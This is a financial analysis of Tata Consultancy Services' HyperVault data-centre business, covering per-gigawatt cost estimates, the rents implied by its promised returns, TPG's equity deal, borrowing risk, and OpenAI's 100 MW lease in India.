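On the October results call, an HSBC analyst told Krithivasan that the global reference cost for 1 GW was "almost $20 billion", about three times what TCS expected to spend. TCS's figure excludes the tenants' computers, and estimates that include them are much higher than $20 billion.

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Cost of 1 GW |
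|---|---|---|
| Nanda, TCS | Passive infrastructure, without interest | $5.1 billion |
| Krithivasan, TCS | Passive infrastructure | $6.7 billion |
| Bernstein, a broker | Whole site with NVIDIA GB200 racks | $35 billion |
| Foxconn, a server manufacturer | Whole site with NVIDIA Vera Rubin racks | up to $47 billion |
| NVIDIA | Whole site | $50–60 billion |

The Bernstein and NVIDIA figures come from Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein thought NVIDIA was looking ahead to more expensive generations of chips. In Bernstein's own estimate, AI processors made up 39% of the cost and networking 13%. Bernstein put each GB200 rack at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Applied to the whole gigawatt, that split gives about $20 billion for hardware and $15 billion for everything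 else.

The $15 billion is still more than twice Krithivasan's figure, partly because building in India is cheaper. Anarock puts average construction costs at about $7 million per MW in India and $11 million worldwide. Bernstein's estimate also includes generators and turbines, which make up about 6% of the total. Nanda said Western developers often have to generate power on site because they cannot get a grid connection, and that India's grid made this unnecessary. Even allowing for these differences, TCS's figures look low by international standards.

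Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* attributes the $47 billion estimate to Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu. The estimate assumes up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each. It may not be independent of Bernstein's estimate, because Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* gives the same rack price as Bernstein's own, and both estimates include an electricity bill of $1.3 billion a year.

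A gigawatt spread over 3,557 racks comes to 281 kW each, or about 225 kW for the computers alone if the site has a PUE of 1.25. This is close to Nanda's average of 240 kW. A building that opens in 2027 or 2028 has to suit the hardware on sale by then, so his densities are more plausible than they sounded in October 2025, when NVIDIA's current racks drew about 135 kW.

### Staying out of chips

At Bernstein's prices, the computing hardware for one 100 MW phase would cost about $2 billion, three times Krithivasan's estimate for the building. Hardware for the full gigawatt would cost about $20 billion, while TCS had $6.3 billion of invested funds.

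Hardware's shorter life also makes it expensive to own. Epoch AI's model spreads each purchase over its useful life and includes the cost of capital. By that measure, a dollar spent on servers costs 24 cents a year, and a dollar spent on the building costs 13 cents. A 1 GW site owned by an American hyperscaler costs about $8.5 billion a year in total. That would rise to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted only three years, and fall to $7 billion if it lasted seven. Nobody knows yet how long today's AI chips will stay worth running. This matters somewhat even to a landlord that owns none of them, because a tenant that badly misjudges how long they will last may struggle to pay the rent.

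TCS did not rule out owning chips. Saluja said eight listeners had asked whether TCS would rent out AI processors as a service. Nanda said the day would come "when we will start graduating towards the active layer", once construction was going well. Seksaria was more guarded and repeated that such a move would depend on a special agreement with an anchor customer. HyperVault's web page, which TCS published in 2026, is closer to Nanda's view and describes the business as "designed to evolve toward active compute-led services over time". The cost and return figures from October 2025 apply only to the passive business.

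### The rent that the promised return requires

Seksaria expected each phase to earn an internal rate of return (IRR) "in mid to high teens" at the project level, which he called comfortably above the cost of capital. Anarock puts that cost at about 11.5% for its imaginary site. TCS gave no rent, but the IRR, the building cost and the timetable together imply one. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

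- HyperVault spends ₹45 crore per MW, evenly over 18 months, and the tenant starts paying for the whole building on the day it is finished.
- The rent stays the same for 15 years, Nanda's minimum time before a major overhaul, and the building is then worth nothing.
- Staff and maintenance cost ₹2 crore per MW a year, the middle of Anarock's ranges.
- Electricity and networking bring in no profit, and there is no tax or borrowing.

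| IRR | Yearly rent per MW if building costs ₹45 crore | Yearly rent per MW if building costs ₹58.7 crore |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | ₹10.0 crore | ₹12.4 crore |
| 17% | ₹10.8 crore | ₹13.5 crore |
| 18% | ₹11.2 crore | ₹14.0 crore |

In the middle row, a rent of ₹10.8 crore leaves ₹8.8 crore after running costs, a little under 20% of the ₹45 crore spent. Part of that ₹8.8 crore has to repay the original cost.

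Some of the assumptions are unfavourable to HyperVault, but changing them lowers the required rent only modestly. If the building went on earning the same rent for another ten years, the rent needed for a 17% IRR would fall from ₹10.8 crore to ₹10.1 crore, because income that far in the future is worth little today when discounted at 17%. If rent and running costs both rose by 3% a year, the starting rent could be ₹9.7 crore. Leaving out tax, however, makes the required rent look too low.

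### How that compares with what Indian data centres earn

Reliable figures for rents are hard to find. JLL expected rents in Mumbai to stay within a narrow range and noted that quoted rents exclude electricity, but it gave no figure. Anarock's range for wholesale space, ₹36 crore to ₹60 crore per MW a year, can't be right, because rents that high would cover the cost of a building in about a year. They also contradict Anarock's own example, in which tenants occupy 27.9 MW of the 30 MW site. The rents listed in that example would bring in about ₹1,520 crore a year, but the stated revenue is ₹402 crore.

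The lower total is much more believable. It comes to revenue of ₹14.4 crore per megawatt (MW) let, but less than half of that is left after running costs. The EBITDA is ₹193 crore, or ₹6.9 crore per MW let. HyperVault would need 15% to 33% more, or ₹8.0 crore to ₹9.2 crore per MW let, although the revenue looks like more than enough. The hypothetical site also differs from HyperVault in that 40% of it is retail space, where rents and costs are both higher. If HyperVault earned ₹6.9 crore per MW, its IRR would be about 12% on a building that cost ₹45 crore per MW and just under 8% on one that cost ₹58.7 crore.

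(Anarock still expects investors in its example to earn 20% to 25%. They do so mostly with borrowed money and by selling the site after five to seven years, at a higher price per MW than Indian data centres fetch today.)

Anarock's profit margin of 48% may also be too high. The rating agency ICRA expected Indian data centre companies to have operating margins of 40% to 41% in FY26. At 40%, revenue of ₹14.4 crore per MW would leave an operating profit of about ₹5.8 crore.

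So data centres in India may well earn less per megawatt than HyperVault needs. The evidence is weak, since it rests mainly on one hypothetical site, but ICRA also warned in 2025 that new entrants were limiting what operators could charge and would reduce returns on new projects.

HyperVault might still charge more than average. At a rent of ₹10.8 crore, a tenant would pay about $1.2 million a year for each megawatt of space, compared with at least $20 million for the chips it installs there. Leaving those chips idle for a few months would cost it far more than a 10% difference in rent, so it has good reason to pay extra for a suitable building that is ready on time. Anarock claims AI-ready sites earn three to five times as much per megawatt as ordinary colocation. It offers no leases as evidence, and a premium that large seems more likely to come from renting out the chips as well.

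A return "at the project level" usually means the return before any borrowing, as in the calculation above, but Seksaria may have meant the return on the owners' share after borrowing, which would be much easier to reach. If lenders provide 70% of the money at 10% and the owners want 17% on the rest, the project as a whole has to earn only about 12%. The rent then falls to about ₹8.8 crore, and the income left after running costs is almost the same as in Anarock's example. In that case the promised return is roughly what the market already offers, whereas under the usual meaning HyperVault has to beat the market.

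### What would break the return

The next table starts from a building that costs ₹45 crore per MW and earns ₹10.8 crore in rent. In the delay cases, HyperVault has spent the money before the wait begins and still collects 15 years of rent after it ends. Running costs stay the same no matter how much of the building is empty.

| Case | IRR |
|---|---|
| Fully let and on time | 17.0% |
| Rent starts 6 months late | 15.5% |
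| Rent starts 1 year late | 14.3% |
| Rent starts 2 years late | 12.4% |
| 90% let throughout | 14.3% |
| 85% let throughout | 13.0% |
| 72% let throughout | 9.2% |
| Building costs ₹58.7 crore per MW | 11.8% |
| 85% let, and rent starts 1 year late | 11.1% |
| 85% let, 1 year late, and building costs ₹58.7 crore | 7.3% |

Leaving a tenth of the building empty for 15 years lowers the IRR as much as a year's delay. If less than about 80% is let, the IRR falls below Anarock's 11.5% cost of capital, and the project destroys value even though it still makes an accounting profit. A delay of about two and a half years would have the same effect. The difference between TCS's own two cost figures changes the IRR more than a two-year delay does.

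The occupancy rates of 85% and 72% are close to actual rates in India. Cushman & Wakefield's *Data Centre H1 2026 Update* (2026) found that 14.9% of colocation capacity was vacant across the country's main cities in the first half of 2026, with 7.9% vacant in Mumbai and 28% in Hyderabad. It attributed Hyderabad's figure mainly to older data centres, because ordinary companies were taking little space and demand was shifting to AI-ready buildings. A new site should do better than that if it has a large tenant, but without one it might not.

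Slower construction does less harm than a delay in rent after the building is finished, because the spending is slower too. If HyperVault spread the same cost over Anarock's 30 months instead of 18, the IRR would fall to 15.4%. The disputed margin on electricity could offset part of this fall. An extra ₹0.5 crore per MW would raise the IRR by about one percentage point, which would not be enough to make up for a half-empty building.

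### Building only against firm demand

TCS's policy was to start building a phase only once an anchor customer had committed to most or all of it. This largely removes the table's low-occupancy cases, which are the most damaging. It also lets HyperVault match the power supply, cooling and racks to a known customer's equipment. Nanda said each building's cost would depend on its design and the rent would reflect that cost, so a signed contract could also protect HyperVault from some of the cost uncertainty.

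Under this policy, HyperVault still has to risk money on a site before a customer signs. Based on Anarock's ranges, a 100 MW site would need about 50 acres at ₹3 crore to ₹10 crore an acre, so the land could cost ₹150 crore to ₹500 crore, or 3% to 11% of the cost of the phase on Nanda's estimate. If no customer came, TCS would lose much less than it would on an empty building, and it could probably sell the land.

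Space that the anchor does not take is harder to protect against vacancy. TCS meant it for businesses and the public sector, but Cushman & Wakefield blames weak demand from ordinary companies for the empty space in Hyderabad. If an anchor took 85% of a phase, HyperVault's IRR would be 13% until it found a customer for the rest.

Very few tenants are large enough to anchor a phase of 100 to 200 MW, which equals 22% to 45% of all the colocation capacity that customers in India signed for in 2025. TCS could not fill the first phase with small contracts from its existing Indian clients, and the start of construction depended on a decision by one of a handful of AI companies and hyperscalers. These are also the tenants best placed to refuse above-market rent.

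## November 2025: TPG's investment and who carries the cost

On 20 November 2025, before HyperVault had found a tenant, TCS and TPG agreed to invest up to ₹18,000 crore (about $2 billion) in it over several years. TPG will provide up to ₹8,820 crore and TCS up to ₹9,180 crore, or roughly $1 billion each. HyperVault will borrow the rest of what it needs to build.

The agreement leaves TCS in control of HyperVault. According to TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2025), TCS appoints a majority of the directors and TPG can appoint up to two. Neither company can sell its shares for three years, except to an affiliate. TCS also agreed to do all its data centre business in India through HyperVault, with some exceptions it did not list. This protects TPG, because TCS could otherwise have kept the best sites for itself.

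### How much of HyperVault TPG will own

TPG is providing 49% of the equity funding, but its final stake could be anywhere from 27.5% to 49%, leaving TCS with 51% to 72.5%. Kotak Neo's *TCS Looks to Rope In TPG for $2 Billion AI Data Centre* and Business Standard both gave TCS's stake as 51%, which is its share of the funding and the minimum it could own.

TCS did not explain the range in its filing. The most likely reason is the type of share TPG is buying. Most of its money goes into compulsorily convertible preference shares, which must later convert into ordinary shares. A contract can make the number of ordinary shares depend on how well the business has done. At TCS's Analyst Day for investors on 17 December 2025, finance chief Samir Seksaria said that a "variable return" agreed with TPG would let TCS "lock in higher returns".

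Suppose the two companies pay in the full ₹18,000 crore and HyperVault's shares are later worth ₹54,000 crore. With a 49% stake, TPG would have ₹26,460 crore, three times its money. With 27.5%, it would have ₹14,850 crore, or 1.7 times its money, while TCS would have 4.3 times its own. But if the shares were still worth ₹18,000 crore, TPG would lose 44% with a 27.5% stake. TPG is unlikely to have agreed to that, so the low end of the range probably applies only if HyperVault does very well.

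TPG's stake could also shrink if another shareholder joined. In October, Seksaria was open to several partners, including a technology company, and to a different combination for each phase. But Outlook Business' *TCS Signs Up with TPG for ₹18,000 Cr Data Centre Play* reports that TPG will be the only partner.

### Where the rest of the money comes from

The $2 billion of equity covers less than a third of the planned cost. Outlook Business converts the $6.5 billion estimate for 1 GW into about ₹57,600 crore, which would break down like this:

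| Source | ₹ crore | $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | up to 9,180 | 1.0 | 16% |
| TPG | up to 8,820 | 1.0 | 15% |
| Loans | about 39,600 | 4.5 | 69% |
| Total | about 57,600 | 6.5 | 100% |

At the upper estimate of $7 billion, the loans would come to $5 billion, or 71% of the total. On the October investor call, Seksaria would not give a debt-to-equity ratio, but he said it would be typical of data centres and that TCS was in advanced talks with several banks.

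The budget has since grown. In September 2026 TCS said that HyperVault "and its partners" would invest up to ₹70,000 crore in the Hyderabad campus alone. If the owners contribute no more than ₹18,000 crore, the other ₹52,000 crore, or 74% of the total, must come from elsewhere. Keeping loans at 69% of the total would take nearly ₹4,000 crore more equity than TCS and TPG have agreed to provide. The shortfall isn't an immediate problem, because HyperVault is building in phases and can put rent from the first buildings towards later ones. The "partners" may also include companies other than TPG.

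Very little of the equity had been invested by the spring of 2026. TCS's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026) reports that TPG made its first payment on 9 March, of ₹199.36 crore. This bought 49% of HyperVault, counting the preference shares as already converted. If TCS paid the same price per share, it had put in about ₹207 crore, which would bring the total to ₹407 crore, or 2.3% of the ₹18,000 crore. At the prices Anarock gives, that would buy the land for a 100 MW site but would not cover much of the building.

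The owners have probably paid in more since then, because HyperVault had secured land in Hyderabad by September. It is unclear how much equity they had contributed by late 2026 or whether HyperVault had drawn any loans.

### What TPG brings and what it gets

TPG managed $286 billion for investors when it signed the agreement. Its investment comes partly from TPG Rise Climate, its climate investment business, and partly from its Asian property business. Jim Coulter, TPG's executive chairman, said that data centres combine green energy, technology and property, and that TPG would contribute its expertise in all three. That expertise could be useful to TCS, which had never rented out data centres.

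TCS gave mainly financial reasons for the deal in its press release, saying that having TPG as a partner would reduce its capital outlay and "drive stronger returns to its shareholders". Sharing the cost does reduce TCS's outlay, but it does not by itself raise TCS's rate of return. If a partner pays half the cost and takes half the profit, that rate stays the same. It would rise only if TPG ended up with less than 49%.

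TPG's money mainly limits how much TCS can lose. TCS did not need the cash, since it had $6.3 billion of invested funds in September 2025, three times the equity that the two companies promised together.

TPG bought its shares cheaply, at their face value of ₹100 each, even though OpenAI had signed up as the first customer a month earlier. In October, Kawaljeet Saluja of Kotak had asked whether TCS might get a better valuation by waiting two or three years, until the first capacity was running. TCS chose to share the early risk instead, and the variable stake may be TPG's way of compensating TCS if the project succeeds.

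Private equity firms usually sell their investments after several years. If the three-year lock-in runs from March 2026, TPG could sell from March 2029. By then the first building might have been earning rent for a year or so, and most of the gigawatt would still be unbuilt. The agreement gives TPG exit rights, but TCS has not published the details. If those rights let TPG require TCS to buy its shares, TCS could end up paying much more than ₹9,180 crore.

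### What borrowing does to the owners' return

If the mid-to-high-teens return that Seksaria expected from each phase is the return before borrowing, the owners could earn far more.

The table below uses the same building as the earlier calculations, at ₹45 crore per MW and a full rent of ₹10.8 crore a year. Lenders provide 70% of the cost at 10% interest. HyperVault adds the interest to the loan until the rent starts, then repays the loan in equal instalments over 15 years. The figures exclude tax.

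| Case | Return on the whole project | Return to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| Fully let and on time | 17.0% | 31% |
| Rent starts 1 year late | 14.3% | 23% |
| 85% let throughout | 13.0% | 19% |
| Building costs ₹58.7 crore per MW | 11.8% | 16% |
| 72% let throughout | 9.2% | 7% |
| 50% let throughout | 1.6% | cannot repay the loan |

Borrowing raises the owners' return as long as the project earns more than the 10% it pays its lenders. They still earn a good return after a year's delay or with a moderately expensive building, so the plan is more robust than the project-level figures suggest. If the project earns less than 10%, borrowing reduces their return. When less than about 58% of the building is let, the rent doesn't cover running costs and loan payments, and the owners must either put in more money or let HyperVault default. Without loans, a half-empty building would still be a poor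 investment, but HyperVault would not go bankrupt.

The chance of default therefore depends mostly on the anchor customer. TCS repeated in January 2026 that it would build only for a signed anchor. This policy protects the lenders from a building that is empty at the start, but not from a tenant that stops paying in year six.

### How much TCS could lose

At the Analyst Day, Seksaria put the effect on TCS's balance sheet at "not more than" $1 billion over seven years, which matches the ₹9,180 crore. He also mentioned the $1 billion that TCS spends every year on staff training, research and specialised infrastructure. That sum does not include HyperVault.

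For TCS, $1 billion is not a large amount. Its free cash flow was $1.4 billion in the December 2025 quarter alone, and its invested funds had risen to $7.1 billion by the end of that quarter. Spread evenly over seven years, TCS's contribution comes to about $150 million a year. If HyperVault failed after TCS had paid in the full amount, TCS would lose about ten weeks of its FY25 profit.

The loans are more than four times TCS's contribution. HyperVault is a separate limited company, and Seksaria described it as a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to hold one project. Its shareholders do not have to repay its debts unless they have guaranteed them. TCS did not mention a guarantee in its November filing, and Seksaria's $1 billion limit would be misleading if there were one. But the filing only summarises the terms, and TCS signed it before HyperVault announced any loans. Banks often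 ask a project's owners for some form of support, especially during construction.

TCS might also choose to rescue HyperVault. Lenders to other Tata companies count on such help. CARE Ratings' *Tata Teleservices Limited* (2025) explains that the agency's rating of the telecoms company's debt primarily reflects the support it expects from Tata Sons. HyperVault's tenants are companies that TCS wants as partners and customers in its main business, so TCS would lose more than its shares in a default. Repaying $4.5 billion to $5 billion would use up most of TCS's invested funds. An early rescue would require much less, since the loans for a first phase of 100 MW would total only about $350 million to $470 million.

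TCS's legal exposure is therefore probably limited to about $1 billion, and its practical exposure could be several times that once HyperVault is large.

Even without a guarantee, the loans will appear in TCS's accounts. A company normally has to include all the assets and debts of a subsidiary it controls, however many shares others own. TCS had no debt apart from leases in FY25. If the full gigawatt were built, TCS would report nearly ₹40,000 crore of loans, and its property and equipment would be about six times the FY25 figure. Seksaria called the effect on the balance sheet "very marginal", which is fair for the money TCS itself puts in but not for the balance sheet investors will see.

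### The effect on return on equity

Management's claim that HyperVault would reduce return on equity (ROE) only slightly is easier to check. TCS's ROE was 52.2% in FY25, and the effect of investing ₹9,180 crore depends on how much HyperVault earns and what TCS would otherwise have done with the money.

HyperVault earns nothing while it is building, but it could earn about 15% on its equity once it is fully let. For the building in the table above, annual rent of ₹10.8 crore leaves ₹8.8 crore after running costs. Subtracting ₹3 crore for depreciation over 15 years, about ₹3.2 crore for interest, and tax at 25% leaves a profit of about ₹2 crore on ₹13.5 crore of equity.

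If TCS would otherwise have paid the ₹9,180 crore to shareholders, keeping it raises TCS's equity. If the money would otherwise have stayed in TCS's investments, equity is unchanged and TCS loses only the interest, assumed in the table to be 7% before tax.

| Case | Profit (₹ crore) | Equity (₹ crore) | ROE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY25, without HyperVault | 48,797 | 93,500 | 52.2% |
| Money kept from shareholders, still building | 48,797 | 102,680 | 47.5% |
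| Money kept from shareholders, fully let | 50,174 | 102,680 | 48.9% |
| Money from existing investments, still building | 48,315 | 93,500 | 51.7% |
| Money from existing investments, fully let | 49,692 | 93,500 | 53.1% |

The largest drop is just under five percentage points, and that is if TCS invests the whole amount at once and earns nothing on it. TCS will spread the payments over years, and some buildings will bring in rent before work starts on others. If the money comes out of idle funds, HyperVault could raise ROE slightly, because rent pays better than bank deposits and bonds. Seksaria told the Analyst Day that six close competitors had an average ROE of about 23.6%, and that the best had 30%. TCS would stay well ahead of them in every case, so management is right about ROE.

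But on the October call Seksaria went further, saying he did not see a major drag on "any of the return ratios". ROE is the ratio that makes a business like this look best, because it leaves out both the loans and TPG's money. Saluja had also asked about return on capital employed, which counts all the money in a business, whoever provided it. Adding ₹57,600 crore of data centres that earn a little under 10% after tax would lower TCS's return on all its capital from about 52% to about 36%. That is still high, but the fall is large, and TCS would look noticeably less asset-light.

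### Dividends

At the Analyst Day, Seksaria repeated TCS's policy of returning 80% to 100% of free cash flow, after all investments, to shareholders. TCS's own contribution to HyperVault would reduce free cash flow by less than 3% a year at the December quarter's pace, so the effect on shareholder payouts would be small.

The first dividend after the agreement gave shareholders no reason to worry. In January 2026 the board recommended ₹57 a share, including a special payment of ₹46. With about 3.6 billion shares, the total was about ₹20,600 crore, more than twice the maximum TCS has committed to HyperVault.

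The effect could be larger once construction is fully under way. TCS's group accounts will include everything HyperVault spends on buildings, even though lenders and TPG will provide most of the money. That spending would be about $1.1 billion a year if HyperVault completes the gigawatt in six years. Seksaria did not specify whether the policy would count all of it or only TCS's own payments. If all of it counts, the free cash flow available for dividends would fall by about a fifth.

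## February 2026: OpenAI's contract for 100 megawatts

OpenAI became HyperVault's first customer three months after the TPG agreement. On 18 February 2026, at the India AI Impact Summit in Delhi, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would take 100 MW of capacity, "with potential to scale to 1 gigawatt over time". A press release from Tata Group (2026) the next day describes a multi-year partnership in which TCS will develop 100 MW in an initial phase, "with an option to scale to 1 GW".

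TCS had promised to build only for signed customers, in phases of 100 to 200 MW. OpenAI's 100 MW contract was enough to fill the smallest phase, so HyperVault had a reason to start building. The other 900 MW of the plan still had no customer.

### The published terms and the missing ones

Neither company published the rent, the length of the lease, the site, the start date, the penalty for leaving early or the supplier of the chips.

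HyperVault's profit depends on the length of the contract, and "multi-year" could mean three years or fifteen. At a rent of ₹10.8 crore per MW a year, the middle of the range worked out earlier, HyperVault would collect ₹44 crore per MW after running costs in five years, slightly less than the ₹45 crore that Deepesh Nanda expected the building to cost. With a five-year lease, HyperVault would need a renewal to make any profit.

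It is also unclear which OpenAI company is the tenant. If a local subsidiary signed the lease, a lender would want the parent to guarantee the rent. As for the chips, TCS's October plan left them to the tenant, and nothing the companies have said suggests that OpenAI's contract is different. (TCS announced a collaboration with the chip designer AMD in the same quarter, but did not connect it with OpenAI.)

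The two announcements also differ on expansion, with one referring to an option and the other to "potential". An option normally gives a tenant the right to take more space on agreed terms, and the landlord must be able to supply it, while "potential" commits neither side. Aarthi Subramanian, TCS's chief operating officer, used both ideas on the April results call, first speaking of an option, then describing the 100 MW as "committed capacity" and the rest of the gigawatt as an "opportunity" (TCS, *Financial Results Q4 & Full Year FY 2026 Conference Call*, 2026).

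HyperVault has since acted as if it could sell the remaining 900 MW to other customers. Subramanian said TCS was having similar conversations with other AI companies and hyperscalers. In September HyperVault announced its Hyderabad campus, also of up to 1 GW, for AI companies and hyperscalers in general. It would build the campus in phases as customers required, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). If HyperVault had reserved 900 MW for OpenAI, it would have had little left to offer anyone else, unless it planned to build well beyond 1 GW.

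"Committed" is the firmest word TCS has used about the first 100 MW. It probably means that OpenAI has agreed to rent the space, but it could also mean that TCS has promised to build it. Subramanian said on the same call that talks with hyperscalers and leading AI companies had moved on to design, security, site checks and "commercial structuring". If OpenAI was one of those companies, it and TCS may still not have agreed on a price two months after the announcement.

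TCS's order book raises a similar doubt. In the quarter when it announced the OpenAI deal, TCS signed contracts worth $12 billion and named three "mega deals", with Marks & Spencer, a British telecoms operator and an American pharmacy chain. OpenAI was not on the list, although a ten-year lease of 100 MW would probably be worth more than $1 billion and TCS had called an $800 million contract with SKF a mega deal in July. TCS may keep data centre leases out of an order book designed for services, or the final lease may still have been unsigned at the end of March.

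On the July call, chief executive K. Krithivasan mentioned HyperVault briefly but said nothing about OpenAI's building (TCS, *Transcript for Earnings Conference Call*, 2026). No analyst asked about the lease on either call.

Nanda expected a phase to take 18 months once the land was available, and HyperVault announced in early September 2026 that it had secured the Hyderabad land. If OpenAI's building is going there, the first rent would arrive around March 2028, two years after the contract was announced. Krithivasan had spoken of "land parcel finalizations" in April, so HyperVault may have had this site before September, or a different one.

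### What the first 100 MW would earn

The rent is unpublished, so the best guide is what HyperVault needs to charge to earn the return it promised. The table applies the earlier figures to 100 MW and compares the results with TCS's FY26 revenue of ₹267,021 crore ($30.017 billion). It uses that year's average exchange rate of about ₹89 to the dollar.

| Yearly rent per MW | What it would achieve | Yearly rent from 100 MW | Share of TCS's FY26 revenue |
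|---|---|---|---|
| ₹8.8 crore | 17% for the owners, with borrowing, on a ₹45 crore building | ₹880 crore ($99 million) | 0.33% |
| ₹10.0 crore | 15% for the whole project, same building | ₹1,000 crore ($112 million) | 0.37% |
| ₹10.8 crore | 17% for the whole project, same building | ₹1,080 crore ($121 million) | 0.40% |
| ₹14.0 crore | 18% for the whole project, ₹58.7 crore building | ₹1,400 crore ($157 million) | 0.52% |

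OpenAI's first phase would therefore add at most about half a percent to TCS's revenue. Annualised revenue from TCS's existing AI services rose from $2.3 billion in the March quarter to $2.6 billion in the June quarter, an increase of about twice the yearly rent from OpenAI.

Two details could change the reported figure. HyperVault may count the electricity it supplies as revenue, which could add ₹800 crore to ₹1,200 crore a year at Anarock's prices but little or no profit. The 100 MW may also be the site's total power supply. If so, and if OpenAI pays only for the power available to its computers, the rent would be 23% lower at a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3.

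Profit would be smaller still. At the earlier estimate of about ₹2 crore per MW after interest, depreciation and tax, 100 MW would earn about ₹200 crore a year. TCS's share would be ₹102 crore to ₹145 crore, depending on how much of HyperVault TPG ends up owning. TCS's net margin of 19.8% in FY26 implies a profit of nearly ₹53,000 crore, so OpenAI's building would add 0.2% to 0.3% to TCS's profit.

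Even a fully let gigawatt at the same rents would bring in revenue equal to only 3% to 5% of TCS's current total. That could matter for growth, since TCS's revenue fell 2.4% at constant exchange rates in FY26. But the 100 MW OpenAI has agreed to take is too small to make a noticeable difference to TCS's results.

### Why OpenAI wants computers in India

OpenAI made the deal part of a wider programme called OpenAI for India. It said more than 100 million people in India were using ChatGPT every week, and that running its models there would let it respond faster, comply with rules on where data is kept, and handle government and other critical work that has to meet security requirements.

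The gain in speed is small for most users. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond. A request from Delhi to the east coast of the United States, some 12,000 km away, therefore takes at least 120 milliseconds for the round trip, and longer in practice because cables do not run straight. A data centre 1,000 km away could cut that to about 10 milliseconds. Someone waiting several seconds for a written answer would hardly notice the difference. The delay is more annoying in a spoken conversation, and it adds up when an AI agent makes dozens of requests one after another.

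Data rules are a better reason, because a customer that must keep its data in India can't use a model that runs only abroad. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, has required payment companies to store payment data in the country since 2018. Banks and government departments are also more likely than students to pay for AI under contract. A HyperVault site would meet a rule about location, but OpenAI, an American company, would still control the computers.

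OpenAI's other Indian plans fit this explanation, since it would not need most of them if it only wanted cheap space to train models. It said it would open offices in Mumbai and Bengaluru in 2026, adding to the one in New Delhi, and it listed partnerships with Indian companies including PhonePe, a payments firm, and HCLTech, a competitor of TCS. It is also providing universities and colleges with more than 100,000 licences for its education product.

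These reasons make OpenAI's demand for capacity in India more credible, but they also make that demand depend on its business there. Revenue is hard to judge from a count of weekly users, and OpenAI did not give a figure for Indian sales. If most Indian users stay on the free service and government work is slow to arrive, OpenAI could serve those users from abroad and would have little reason to expand beyond 100 MW.

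### What Tata is buying from OpenAI

TCS and the wider Tata Group became OpenAI's customers in the same deal. Tata will give employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, and TCS's engineers will use Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. TCS and OpenAI will jointly develop and sell AI products for particular industries, and TCS will install OpenAI's systems for clients around the world. TCS also became the first organisation outside the United States to join OpenAI's certification scheme, and it will work with the OpenAI Foundation on AI training for young Indians.

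OpenAI may therefore be renting from TCS partly because TCS buys from OpenAI. If so, the lease is weaker evidence that AI companies want HyperVault's space.

How justified the suspicion is depends on the number of licences, which differs widely between the two announcements. OpenAI said the rollout would start with "hundreds of thousands of TCS employees" and extend across Tata over several years. Tata said in its release that "several thousand" employees across the whole group would get access. Neither announcement includes a price, so the table calculates the yearly cost at two invented prices and compares it with a rent of $121 million.

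| Employees with licences | Cost at $10 a month each | Cost at $30 a month each |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $0.6 million (0.5% of rent) | $1.8 million (1.5%) |
| 200,000 | $24 million (20%) | $72 million (60%) |
| 500,000 | $60 million (50%) | $180 million (149%) |

Tata's purchase from OpenAI is tiny compared with the rent OpenAI pays if Tata's figure is right, but it could equal a large part of that rent, or even exceed it, if OpenAI's figure is right.

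Even then, OpenAI probably did not take the space just to sell licences. It has to fill the building with computers, and at the prices Bernstein gives, the hardware for 100 MW would cost about $2 billion. OpenAI would not spend that much to win sales of $72 million a year unless it also had a use for the computers.

TCS also has its own reasons to buy such tools. Krithivasan said in July that TCS typically passes on productivity gains of 10% to 15% to its clients, which it can hardly do without AI software. That month he also described a partnership with Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, that includes joint selling and 50,000 licences for Claude models. TCS announced no data centre lease with Anthropic, so it evidently buys from AI companies that are not its tenants. It would probably have bought something from OpenAI even without the data centre contract.

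The deal is decent evidence that OpenAI wants capacity in India, but weaker evidence of what it would pay for that capacity alone. Subramanian described TCS's agreements with AI companies as "360-degree partnerships", in which the AI companies can rent from HyperVault, sell to TCS and work with it on products and sales. Companies that negotiate these terms together can accept a worse price on one part in return for a better price on another, so even a published rent might not be a market rent.

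TPG's stake in HyperVault makes HyperVault less likely to charge OpenAI a low rent so that TCS can get cheap software. TPG would bear up to 49% of the loss but has no stake through HyperVault in TCS's software business, so its directors would have good reason to object. They would have no such reason if TCS overpaid for software in return for a high rent, because TPG would share the benefit and TCS's shareholders would bear the cost.

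Samir Seksaria, TCS's finance chief, said that investment in partnerships, including those with OpenAI, AMD and ServiceNow, together with extra marketing, reduced TCS's operating margin by half a percentage point in the March quarter. That is about ₹350 crore, a third of the annual rent that OpenAI's building might bring in, although much of the spending had nothing to do with OpenAI.

HyperVault is showing early signs of a return. In July Krithivasan credited its partnerships with bringing in two very large IT services contracts that were entirely new to TCS. Analysts had doubted in October 2025 that data centres would help sell services, and his claim is the best evidence so far that they can. But he did not name the clients or explain how the partnerships had helped, and the clients may have been HyperVault's suppliers rather than its tenants.

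### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI's revenue could easily cover this lease. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts the company's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The rent on 100 MW would be about 0.25% of that, and the hardware would cost about 4% of one year's revenue.

However, OpenAI spends far more than it earns, and its revenue has stopped growing for the moment. In November its annualised revenue was about the same as two months earlier, and 20% below what it had hoped for. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, attributes this to the poor reception of its newest model. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (roughly, "OpenAI is stuck on growth"; 2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that in October the company had expected to reach $70 billion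 or more by the end of the year.

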